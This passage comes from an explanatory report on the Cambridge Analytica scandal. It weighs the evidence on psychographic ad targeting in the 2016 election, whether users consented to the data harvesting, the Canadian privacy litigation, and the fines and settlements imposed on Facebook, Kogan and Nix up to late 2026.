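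The studies also differ in whether the researchers knew people's personalities or had to guess them. Simchon and colleagues used a questionnaire, which a campaign can't give to millions of voters. Suppose that a matching message does slightly better than a neutral one, and a mismatching message does worse by the same amount. If a campaign guesses correctly for 60% of people, which is about what scores like Kogan's allow, its mistakes with the other 40% reduce the total gain to a fifth of what it would be with perfect knowledge. The product studies guessed personality from likes, so their results already include errors of this kind.

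Finally, studies of personality targeting have measured clicks, ratings, attitudes and voting intentions, and the evidence is best for the outcomes furthest from an actual vote. Argyle and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a candidate who took the position in the message, and found effects similar in size to those on attitudes. But the candidate was imaginary and had no party label or opponent.

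### From percentage points to votes

An illustrative example shows what these effects could mean in an election. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to the advertiser.

Suppose a million voters watch an advertisement and it wins over 0.5% of them, or 5,000 votes. If targeting made the advertisement 70% more persuasive, the headline figure from Tappin and colleagues, it would win 8,500 votes, or 3,500 more.

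Participants in an experiment are paid to watch, whereas Facebook users scroll past most advertisements. The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and an advertisement is unlikely to last better. If one person in five watches and 40% of the effect survives until polling day, the numbers fall sharply:

| Votes won per million people reached | Generic | Targeted | Due to targeting |
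|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches and nothing fades | 5,000 | 8,500 | 3,500 |
| One in five watches | 1,000 | 1,700 | 700 |
| One in five watches and 40% of the effect lasts | 400 | 680 | 280 |

The result of the 2016 election would have changed if about 40,000 people in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had switched from Trump to Clinton. If targeting added 3,500 votes per million people reached, a campaign trying to gain that many votes through targeting alone would have had to reach more than 11 million people in those three states, where about 14 million voted. At 280 votes per million, it would have had to reach 143 million people, more than voted in the whole country.

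The example leaves out repetition. Campaigns show people many advertisements over several months, and the effects may build up, although nobody knows by how much. But every cell would be zero if the example used Kalla and Broockman's estimate for general elections. At least the last column would also be zero if the 70% were replaced with the extra gain that Tappin and colleagues found from adding further attributes to the first one. That extra gain is arguably the better comparison for Kogan's personality scores, since Trump's campaign already had data on voters' party leanings.

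### What can be said about 2016

Neither Cambridge Analytica nor anyone else is known to have run an experiment during the 2016 campaign that withheld the firm's targeted advertisements from a random group of voters and compared how that group voted with how the others did. Without such an experiment, a campaign can't tell from clicks how many votes it gained, so the firm's executives had no good way of knowing whether their boasts were true.

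Psychographic targeting with Kogan's data is very unlikely to have decided the election. The scores predicted any one person's personality only slightly better than chance, and it isn't clear how far Trump's campaign used them to match advertisements to personalities. Those advertisements would also have had to work better than ones targeted by party, in the kind of election where persuasion is least effective.

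The campaign may have gained more from Facebook itself. It ran millions of versions of its advertisements, and Facebook's software tried to show each one to the people most likely to respond. This automatic targeting, which made the cosmetics study hard to interpret, is available to every advertiser and requires no theory of personality or harvested profile. How many votes it won is also unknown.

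The findings on persuasion apply less to the voters whom the campaign had marked "Deterrence". Discouraging someone from voting differs from changing their mind, because a lukewarm supporter can stay at home without liking the other candidate. It is also worth half as much, since it takes one vote from the opponent without adding one to the campaign's total. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* concludes that such efforts probably work to some extent. If Cambridge Analytica's data affected the result anywhere, this seems a more plausible route than targeting by personality. It would depend on the campaign having sent discouraging advertisements to those voters, which its staff denied.

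## Did the people whose data was taken consent?

Most of them did not. About 300,000 people clicked to let the quiz app read their Facebook profiles, but Kogan had misled many of them about what it would collect and why. Nobody asked these users' friends, who were almost all of the people affected. There is no sign that anyone in either group knowingly agreed to let a political consultancy have the results. Canadian courts have disagreed about whether Facebook broke the law by relying on the permissions it had, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case in March 2026.

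People can click to agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. The usual standard is therefore *meaningful consent*, which means agreement by someone who could reasonably understand what would be done with the data, by whom and with what consequences.

### What Facebook thought its users had agreed to

Facebook pointed to its published policies, its settings and its contracts with developers. To join, users had to accept the Terms of Service, which were about 4,500 words long. By accepting them, users also confirmed that they had read the 9,100-word Data Policy, which explained that friends' apps could ask for their information. Users could change their privacy settings, turn off apps or consult the help pages, and developers had to promise not to sell the data they obtained. Rennie describes all of this in the Canadian appeal judgment.

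At 240 words a minute, the two documents would take about 57 minutes to read. Zuckerberg told the US Senate that he imagined most people did not read them in full. People often accept contracts they haven't read, and courts usually hold them to the terms, so this alone doesn't defeat Facebook's argument. But the argument has to cover four different acts: the installer's click, the sharing of friends' data, the inference of unstated traits, and the resale for political use.

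### The installer's click

People who installed an app had by far the best chance to say no. Before the app could read any data, Facebook showed them the categories of data the app requested and a link to the app's privacy policy. By 2014, they could also refuse individual categories. Half of the survey participants at first refused to log in.

Some of those who agreed later may have done so because of the false promise that the app would not collect their names. Canadian privacy law forbids obtaining consent through deception, and it is hard to think of a theory of consent that would allow it. Facebook could fairly reply that Kogan told this particular lie. (Whether Facebook deceived users itself is a separate matter, on which a New Mexico jury found against the company in 2026, according to CTV News' *U.S. judge orders Meta to pay US$25 billion* (2026).)

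The people who installed the app consented to much less than what happened. They agreed to let a stranger's quiz read their profiles and likes, and those who joined through Kogan's laboratory agreed to take part in research.

### The friends' data

Each installer also gave permission on behalf of a few hundred other people. Facebook reasoned that people who show their likes to friends accept that the friends may pass them on. This reasoning has some merit, since people can't stop a friend from repeating what they say over dinner. But the friend chooses what to repeat, while an installer handed over every friend's likes at once, in a form that a computer could process, mostly without knowing what those likes were.

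A friend who read the whole Data Policy would have learned little about the risk. Facebook's example was a music app that lets people see what their friends are listening to. Facebook added that an app could use a friend's information "only in connection with the person that gave the permission", which was false in Kogan's case. Rennie wrote that friends had in effect accepted that their data might go to "an unknown app, at an unknown time in the future", for a purpose they could not know. The Canadian regulator had evidence that Facebook knew users were "often surprised" to find that a friend had shared their information with an app.

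Facebook's opt-out settings are only limited evidence of consent. A person who left the default setting unchanged may have approved of it or may never have heard of it, and Facebook could not tell which.

### The inference

Facebook's policies and settings governed who could see a piece of information, but not what someone could infer from it. A friend who liked "Curly Fries" had made that like visible to other people, but had not agreed to let anyone use it to estimate their intelligence.

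People who installed the app and filled in its personality questionnaire presumably expected somebody to score their personality. They were much less likely to expect their answers to be used to train a model to score their friends, and the friends had no reason to expect a score.

Consent that covers only the raw data can miss the most sensitive part, which is what others can infer from it. The models in the 2013 Cambridge study picked out gay men largely from likes that had no obvious connection to sexuality. Arguably, a neighbour needs no permission to guess how a household votes from a campaign sign in its garden, but that household chose to announce its view. European law partly addresses the problem by protecting some inferred traits, such as political opinions, as strictly as stated ones.

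Kogan's personality scores were not very accurate, which limits how much they revealed about any one person. The inaccuracy doesn't affect whether people consented to them, and people can object to being scored even if the score is wrong.

### The resale for politics

Facebook could not argue that users had agreed to the sale of their data by accepting its rules, because those rules forbade the sale. It argued instead that Kogan had broken his contract and that it was entitled to expect him to keep it. That argument defends Facebook against blame but is not evidence that users consented.

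GSR's later terms of use reserved the right to sell and license participants' data, which broke Facebook's rules. A participant who read the terms could have learned that a sale was possible. But according to the Canadian regulator, the app's privacy policy did not mention targeting political advertisements, and participants' friends were not shown any of these documents.

Time magazine reported in November 2012 that more than a million supporters of Barack Obama's campaign had let its Facebook app look at their lists of friends, so that it could suggest whom they should contact. Those supporters knew that they were dealing with a campaign and roughly why it wanted the data. Their friends, however, had no more say than the friends of people who installed Kogan's app. Anyone who objects to SCL/CA because it used friends' data without asking them should therefore object to the Obama app as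 well, but someone who objects only to the deception and the resale need not.

### The Canadian case

Canada's Privacy Commissioner sued Facebook in February 2020 under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for businesses. Under this law, a person's consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect them to understand the "nature, purpose and consequences" of what they are agreeing to.

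The Federal Court (2023) dismissed the case. Rennie later recounted that Justice Manson had found himself in an "evidentiary vacuum". The Commissioner had not used the office's powers to compel evidence from Facebook, had called no experts on what Facebook could have done differently, and had brought no evidence from users about what they had understood. Manson was unwilling to guess from pictures of Facebook's policies what a user would have read. He also held that Facebook's duty to safeguard data ended once it had disclosed the data to an app. *Key Lessons from Meta's Victory Against the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2023), by McCarthy Tétrault, which represented Facebook, calls this the first ruling by any court in the world on the merits of a case arising from Cambridge Analytica.

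In September 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. Rennie, who wrote the judgment, held that the missing witnesses did not matter. The "reasonable person" is a legal standard that judges construct, so one or two users describing their own expectations could not settle what that standard required. The court also had plenty of other evidence, including the policies and Zuckerberg's testimony.

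Rennie then considered friends and installers separately, which Manson had not done. The friends were the easier group because they never saw the permission screen or the app's privacy policy. They had no way to learn what Kogan wanted their data for, whatever a survey of their expectations might show.

For people who installed the app, Rennie asked whether a reasonable person downloading a personality quiz would have understood the risk that it would take their data and their friends' data and use both in breach of Facebook's own rules. He concluded that they would not. The important terms were in the Data Policy, which users accepted only by accepting a different document, and the two documents together were as long as an Alice Munro short story. Many settings shared data by default, and users could not negotiate the terms. Rennie conceded that the outcome might have been different if the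 law required only contractual consent.

This part of the ruling is easier to dispute. Hardly anyone who hands over data accepts the risk that the recipient will break its promises. A patient who lets a hospital send records to a specialist has still consented to the transfer, even if the specialist later sells the records. Rennie answered that reasonable users would expect Facebook to have strong protections against dishonest apps, and that Facebook had taken a hands-off approach. If so, the main wrong done to people who installed the app may have been poor supervision, and calling it that would be clearer than concluding that they had never consented.

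The court did find that Facebook had separately failed to supervise apps. Facebook argued that nobody could read the privacy policies of millions of apps. Rennie replied that Facebook had invited those apps onto its platform because it wanted to make money, and loosely compared it to a bar that lets in too many customers and can't control them. He also emphasized Facebook's own figure that, in 2013, 46% of developers had not reviewed its rules since launching their apps. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would include developers who had read the rules carefully just before launch.

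Facebook could have met a narrower duty without reading millions of policies. A Facebook witness described requests for unnecessary data, like the one Kogan made in May 2014, as "red flags". An employee who investigated the app then would have found no sale, because GSR had not yet signed its contract with SCL. But the employee could have ended the app's access to friends' data that it did not need.

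Facebook also argued that it was unfair to punish a system the regulator had accepted. The Commissioner's office had dropped its demand for a ban on collecting friends' data, and in 2010 it wrote that Facebook had satisfied its commitments. Rennie acknowledged that the office had used broad language, but held that it had also urged Facebook to keep improving its oversight of developers, and that the 2010 letter could not excuse what Facebook did years later. It is still awkward for the regulator that it once accepted much the same system.

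The appeal court declared that Facebook had broken the law between 2013 and 2015. It did not decide whether to order changes to Facebook's current practices, and it suspended its ruling that December. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal. According to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, the case raises the issues of what meaningful consent requires and how closely an organisation must monitor those it gives data to.

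All nine judges heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved their decision. Swift (2026) reported in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* that Facebook's lawyer was often on the defensive as the judges asked whether the company's policies allowed meaningful consent, though difficult questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the result. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* listed no judgment in early September, and the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) mentioned none when it referred to the case on 26 October.

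### Would a clearer form have been enough?

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, uses the term "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach of giving people information and choices and leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that this often fails even when companies are honest. People rarely read privacy notices, and those who do may misjudge the risks. They deal with too many companies to manage their privacy with each one. They also can't foresee what somebody will learn by combining facts that seemed harmless on their own.

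The last problem applies closely to the friends. If Facebook had asked each of them whether a psychologist could see their likes, many would probably have thought about whether any were embarrassing, but few would have thought about a regression that turned 170 likes into a personality score. Even a clear and honest form that told them who wanted the data would not have made the consequences easy to judge.

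Solove's account fits the installers less well. Half of them refused the first version of the request without needing to understand the mathematics. Their consent failed largely because Kogan lied to them.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, judges a flow of information by the setting in which people share it. She set out this theory, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Every setting has norms about where information may go. For example, patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and a doctor who passes them on to the employer breaks the norms of medicine. Judging a flow of information requires knowing whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

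On this view, the trouble with the quiz app was that people's information reached new recipients on new terms. People showed their likes to friends. The likes then went to a university psychologist, supposedly for research, and scores based on them went to a consultancy for use in elections. The same information could therefore be unremarkable in a friend's news feed and objectionable in a database of voters.

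The norms are harder to identify. Facebook's rules let millions of apps ask for friends' data, and American campaigns had long bought data on voters' incomes and magazine subscriptions. A consultant could claim to have followed the customs of both businesses, apart from the broken contract. Nissenbaum argues that a common practice can still be wrong if it undermines the purpose of its setting, and one purpose of an election is to let voters make up their own minds. People disagree about whether psychographic targeting undermines that purpose, and the weak evidence that it works makes the charge harder to sustain.

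### Why a friend's refusal may not help

Solove and Nissenbaum both describe problems with what happens to a person's own data. Another problem is that a company can learn about someone from data that other people have agreed to give.

Suppose 1,000 people take a personality test and let a company see their likes. Of these, 200 like both a hiking page and a jazz festival, and 130 of the 200 score above average on openness. The company can now guess that anyone who likes both pages has a 65% chance of being above average.

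Nina likes both pages but refuses to take the test. The company still gives her a 65% chance. If she had taken it, the figure would have been either 130 out of 201 (64.7%) or 131 out of 201 (65.2%). Her refusal keeps her answers private, but it makes almost no difference to what the company can guess about her and people like her. Kogan's method worked this way for tens of millions of friends.

If Nina also hid her likes, the company could still guess her party from her friends. Suppose half of all voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each friend has a 60% chance of sharing her party. Five of her friends have revealed their party, and four are Democrats. Each Democratic friend multiplies the odds that Nina is a Democrat by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the Republican friend divides them by 1.5. The resulting odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. That figure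 is too high if the friends know one another, because their views are then not fully independent evidence, but the guess is still better than chance.

Real networks behave similarly. In *You Are Who You Know* (2010), Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues found that they could infer several attributes of Facebook users when as few as 20% of users had revealed theirs.

Even if Nina deleted her Facebook account, SCL/CA could still have scored her, because it scored everyone in its voter database. Someone who had never used Facebook could have received a score based on age, address and shopping habits, though it was probably less accurate. Withholding data gives a person some protection, but not the complete control that "consent" suggests.

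In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who disclose their data determine what companies can infer about everyone who resembles them. Someone who installed the app could have given fully informed consent, for three or four dollars, and still helped to expose people who were paid nothing and would have refused.

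### In defence of consent

Consent is attractive because people want different things. The volunteers who gave their data to David Stillwell's myPersonality app knew that it was for research, and many enjoyed seeing their results. Some voters would be glad for a campaign to know which issues they care about. A law that forbade such uses would overrule these people for the sake of those who would have said no. Solove treats this as a dilemma because consent often means little, but abolishing it would take a choice away from people who sincerely consent.

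It can be reasonable to accept terms without reading them. People rent cars and open bank accounts that way, relying on the company's reputation and on the law to exclude anything outrageous. Treating all those agreements as void would be paternalistic and very inconvenient for everyone involved.

A stricter consent rule would also have stopped most of the collection in 2014. If Facebook had required each person to authorise the app, as it did for most apps after 2015, Kogan would have had data on about 300,000 people instead of up to 87 million. The 250,000 to 270,000 American installers were less than 1% of the 30 million people whose profiles SCL/CA received. The rule would not have stopped Kogan from lying to installers, or SCL/CA from using their answers to make guesses about other people from records it already had. But it would have made those guesses much harder, because SCL/CA would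 have had likes to use in the model only for the installers.

Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes a Canadian bill, introduced that June, that would replace the law at issue in the Facebook case but would still be based on consent. A business could use data without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. According to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*, it would first have to record that interest, assess the effect on privacy and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

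### What else might have stopped it in 2014?

Some legal scholars would make whoever holds the data responsible for protecting users. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), which would bar companies from using people's data against their interests, whatever those people had agreed to. Under such a duty, Facebook would have found it hard to justify letting apps take friends' data by default, or giving Kogan another year of access after deciding that his app was asking for too much. The duty might also have required Facebook to tell people in December 2015 what had happened.

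But such a duty is vague and mostly takes effect when somebody sues afterwards. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company could not put its users first without changing its business if its directors answer to shareholders and its income depends on using people's data to sell advertising. A duty that bound only Facebook would also not have applied to Kogan or SCL/CA.

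If the law had banned campaigns from targeting voters by inferred personality, SCL/CA's main selling point would have been illegal, no matter where the data came from. Kogan could still have collected the data for research. The ban would have needed enforcement, and SCL/CA did not always keep its promises, but its clients were public campaigns with their own lawyers and might have been more cautious. In the United States, such a ban would probably also face a free-speech challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors.

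Collective control is the proposal that most directly addresses Nina's problem. Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data is valuable mainly for what it reveals about groups of people, so people should make decisions about it democratically rather than individually. In *Bottom-up data trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence suggested a more modest version in which people pool their data rights and appoint trustees to bargain for them.

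If Facebook's users had belonged to a data trust in 2014, Kogan would have had to ask its trustees for access to millions of profiles. Unlike any individual who installed his app, the trustees would have had the time to read his terms and the power to demand an audit. But they might well have approved the app, because Kogan presented it as a research tool for psychologists. Their approval would have bound members who disagreed, and the trust could not have stopped people outside it from revealing data that exposed its members.

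## Who was punished, and for what?

Facebook paid nearly all of the fines and settlements. By the end of August 2026 it had agreed to pay about $6.3 billion to American regulators, states and users. In October a judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion to New Mexico alone, which it says it will appeal. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt before any regulator could fine it heavily. Alexander Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies, and Aleksandr Kogan had to destroy his data but paid no fine. Most of the American penalties were for misleading users or investors, and nobody in any of the cases was punished for predicting personality as such.

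| Date | Who brought the case | Legal ground | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | UK Information Commissioner | Unfair processing and poor safeguards | £500,000 |
| July 2019 | Federal Trade Commission | Breaking a 2012 order, deceiving users | $5 billion |
| July 2019 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading investors | $100 million |
| December 2022 | Facebook users (class action) | Privacy and contract claims | $725 million |
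| December 2024 | Australian Information Commissioner | Privacy law | A$50 million |
| July 2025 | Shareholders, in Delaware | Directors' failures of oversight | $190 million, paid to Meta |
| March 2026 | California | Misleading users about control | $50 million |
| August 2026 | 46 other states and two territories | State claims over the scandal | $459.3 million |
| October 2026 | New Mexico | Misleading consumers | $25 billion, appeal expected |

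The table leaves out the Canadian case, which has not led to a fine. The Federal Trade Commission's penalty makes up almost four-fifths of what Facebook agreed to pay, excluding New Mexico.

### Small fines abroad

The Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook first. The £500,000 penalty was the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998 and equalled about six minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The regulator found that Facebook had given developers access to people's data without clear enough consent and had not checked how developers used it. Facebook appealed, pointing out that there was no evidence that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica. In October 2019 it dropped the appeal and paid the fine without admitting liability.

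Italy fined Facebook €1 million in 2019, and Brazil fined it 6.6 million reais. South Korea's 2020 fine of 6.7 billion won (about $6 million) came closest to punishing Facebook for the friend permission itself, because it was for passing data about users' friends to other companies without the friends' consent.

The Australian regulator sued in 2020 on behalf of 311,127 people, of whom only 53 had installed the quiz app. Meta settled in December 2024 by agreeing to fund a A$50 million compensation scheme, again without admitting anything. If everyone affected claimed an equal share, each would get about A$160.

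### The order that Facebook broke

The $5 billion penalty stems from a promise that Facebook made before Kogan's app existed. The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop, and then seek a penalty if the company breaks the order.

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in several ways, including by letting apps access "Friends Only" information through users' friends. Kogan's app, which went live two years later, exploited the same weakness. Facebook settled without paying anything. The order took effect in August 2012 and barred Facebook for 20 years from misrepresenting how far users controlled their information. It also required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing data beyond their privacy settings, run a privacy programme, and have an outside assessor check that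 programme every two years.

In July 2019 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, alleged that Facebook had broken the order. Facebook had warned users on its main privacy settings page that their friends' apps could receive their information. Four months after the order became final, it removed the warning but kept sharing the data. The complaint also alleged that Facebook did not vet developers before giving them access, and that how strictly it enforced its rules depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. Other charges were unrelated to Cambridge Analytica, including one that Facebook had asked for phone numbers to secure people's accounts and then used them for advertising.

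Besides paying the $5 billion, Facebook accepted a new 20-year order. It had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of new products before launch, and cut off developers who would not certify that they followed its rules or would not justify the data they asked for. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and could face personal penalties for a false certificate. A federal court approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, according to PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls*. Judge Timothy Kelly called the alleged conduct "stunning" and wondered whether American privacy law was adequate, but he did not think it was his job to write a tougher deal.

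The FTC later tried to tighten the order, mainly by stopping Meta from making money from data about under-18s. Meta formally opposed the change in a response included in the FTC's case file (FTC, 2025). The two were still arguing about who controls the settlement in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

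### Too little, or too much?

The FTC's commissioners approved the 2019 settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra dissented, arguing that the penalty might be smaller than Facebook's gains from breaking the 2012 order, and that the deal didn't change the business model that had encouraged the breaches. Rebecca Slaughter also dissented, and would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court if they refused tougher terms. Both objected that the settlement released Facebook from liability for every breach of the order up to June 2019, including any that the FTC had not discovered.

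Civil rights and privacy groups also criticized Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, collected statements in *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement*. One complained that the deal gave Facebook "immunity for unspecified violations".

The three commissioners in the majority replied that a court would probably have awarded much less after years of litigation, during which users would have had none of the new protections. They had a reasonable case on the amount, which was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and far larger than any earlier privacy penalty. The settlement also released Facebook from liability for violations that nobody had identified, which is harder to defend.

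Some shareholders thought Facebook had paid too much and sued its directors in Delaware. They alleged that the board had agreed to an outsized settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, PYMNTS reported. Their complaint is compatible with the dissenters', because a payment can be too small to change how a company behaves and still be larger than necessary if part of it bought protection for the chief executive. The court never decided whether the settlement had done so.

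According to Kint, the judge in the Delaware case sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, for erasing messages from a personal account held under a pseudonym. The parties settled in July 2025, after the first day of the trial, and the amount, $190 million, became public that November. The money goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on the company's behalf.

### What investors were told

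The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a narrower case on the same day as the FTC. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about serious risks. For more than two years, Facebook warned in its filings that developers *might* misuse its users' data, when its employees already knew that Kogan had done so. Facebook paid $100 million to settle (Insurance Journal, 2022) and neither admitted nor denied the charge.

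The investors' suit over the fall in Facebook's share price continues in California. The *Fourth Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that Facebook depended on its users' trust for its success and cultivated that trust by telling them they controlled their data.

### Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Nix

The FTC accused Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Nix of deceiving the people who took the survey, mainly by falsely promising not to collect their names. It also accused the company of continuing to claim membership in Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving European data to the United States, after that membership had lapsed.

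Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC in July 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations. They agreed not to mislead people about collecting data, and to destroy any data they still had from the app. Neither paid a fine. The FTC issued its order against Cambridge Analytica that December, when the company had no one left to contest it.

British authorities got slightly further, securing a criminal conviction, but only for disobeying an order about a data request. David Carroll, an American professor, had asked SCL Elections for the data it held on him. The company gave him some of it and told the regulator that he had no more right to it than a member of the Taliban in a cave. It then ignored an order to comply. In January 2019 it pleaded guilty through its administrators and was fined £15,000 plus costs.

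Nix's ban came from the Insolvency Service, the British agency that investigates the directors of failed companies. In September 2020 he signed an undertaking not to run or help to run a British company for seven years from 5 October. He did not dispute that he had caused or permitted SCL Elections or its associated companies to market potentially unethical services, including bribery stings, "honey traps" and campaigns to discourage people from voting. The ban therefore concerned the marketing of these services rather than the use of data, and the Insolvency Service did not have to show that the company had ever carried any of them out.

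### Destroying the model as well as the data

The most influential part of the FTC's orders was a non-monetary requirement to delete the raw Facebook data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated, even partly, from it. This is a *model deletion order*, and lawyers generally treat the Cambridge Analytica order as the first in the United States.

Deleting the data alone would have achieved little, because once Kogan had built his model, he could have scored anyone whose likes he could see without keeping the questionnaires. If a regulator takes only the data, the company can keep using the model it built from them.

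The order covered any model built even partly from Kogan's data. SCL/CA had mixed his data with voter files and consumer records, so the company would have to delete even a model built mainly from data it had bought lawfully if Kogan's had contributed to it. The order was mostly symbolic, since the company was defunct and other people might have had copies.

The FTC then used the remedy against businesses that were still operating. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from customers' photos, after alleging that the company had misled customers about the feature and kept photos it had promised to delete. Chopra wrote approvingly that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without their parents' consent.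 WW also paid $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete models based on images from a face-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Model deletion has an advantage over a fine, which a rich company may regard as the price of the data. But if a thousand of the billion photos used to train a model were obtained unlawfully, destroying the model would punish the company far more than those photos helped it. Regulators would also find it hard to check that no copy remains, as Facebook did with ordinary files. Facebook's own 2019 settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

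### The users' $725 million

Facebook's American users sued as a group, and Meta agreed to settle in December 2022. The judge gave final approval on 10 October 2023, and an appeals court upheld the settlement on 13 February 2025, according to the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld. The firm calls it the largest recovery in any data privacy class action.

Almost anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022 could claim a share of the $725 million settlement, whether or not Kogan's app had reached them. That was roughly 250 million people, or less than $3 each. Most did not claim, and those who did received about $30 on average. As a result, many people were paid even though Kogan never had their data, and many whose data he took got nothing.

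Shortly before approving the first stage of the deal, the judge sanctioned Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, for withholding evidence. He found a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the users' lawyers and push them into settling for less, Kint reported, and ordered Facebook and the firm to pay a total of $925,078.51.

### The states settle

California's case ended on 3 March 2026 with a $50 million penalty and no admission of liability. According to PPC Land, the judgment requires Meta to check at least once a year that apps use data as they told users they would, and to tell people when it confirms that a developer has misused their information. It also bars developers from asking one user for permission to take another user's non-public data, a practice Facebook had mostly stopped in 2015. This ban, like most of the judgment's requirements, expires after three years.

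The other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August 2026, as part of Meta's settlement of a lawsuit over harm to children on Instagram and Facebook. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes time limits for teenagers and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, but doesn't mention Cambridge Analytica. Kint found the word "Cambridge" 45 times in the settlement itself. Meta agreed to pay $459,293,017.80 to 46 states and two territories, which in return gave up their claims over the scandal, including claims based on facts they did not yet know.

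The judge approved Meta's deal with 29 states on 26 August, the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. At least 17 of the 46 states that share the Cambridge Analytica money were not part of that deal.

The District of Columbia sued Facebook in 2018. The case failed in 2023, but an appeals court revived it in 2025. The District had also sued Zuckerberg personally, after a judge refused to let it add him to the first case. He argued that the District could not split its claims between two suits, that an earlier ruling had settled the matter, and that the court had no jurisdiction over him. *Zuckerberg's Dismissal Motion Denied In Facebook Data-Sharing Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge rejected all three arguments. According to *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (MLex,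 2026), she found that the District had alleged enough facts to show that Zuckerberg himself "contributed to and caused" misleading statements. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed. The District joined the child-safety settlement three months later, and it is unclear whether that ended its claims over Cambridge Analytica.

### New Mexico goes to trial

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 and refused to settle. According to Schuettler (2026), in *Nearly a decade after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, New Mexico alone*, New Mexico was the only state to take a Cambridge Analytica case to trial, and it estimated that the quiz app had exposed about 350,000 of its residents. The trial began in Santa Fe on 9 September 2026 and lasted about two weeks.

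On 25 September the jury found that 26 of the 29 statements before it were misleading. The statements covered much more than privacy, although CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* and many other reports presented the verdict as one about privacy. The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 and included claims about how Facebook dealt with misinformation and hate speech, and whether it enforced its rules equally, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). A further group concerned Facebook's promise after the scandal to investigate other apps. The $25 billion penalty is a single sum covering all the misleading statements, so the share for Cambridge Analytica cannot be determined.

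On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew set the amount Meta must pay New Mexico. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) quotes him: "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false." The judge found that Facebook kept making promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them, and that senior executives had overseen a "song sheet" of agreed answers for the public. He also quoted a private email from Zuckerberg about a change to privacy settings. Zuckerberg wrote that the company should give users a chance to change their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

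The most damaging findings directly related to the scandal concern Facebook's app investigation. Mathew found that when Facebook promised to review other apps and tell users about any misuse, it already knew it could not do so properly, because it had kept poor records and had not vetted the developers. He called the investigation "willfully ineffective", according to Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*. A former employee had told the jury that executives were angry about the investigation's cost and pressed for it to finish, as Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* reported. Facebook notified users about only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

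### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

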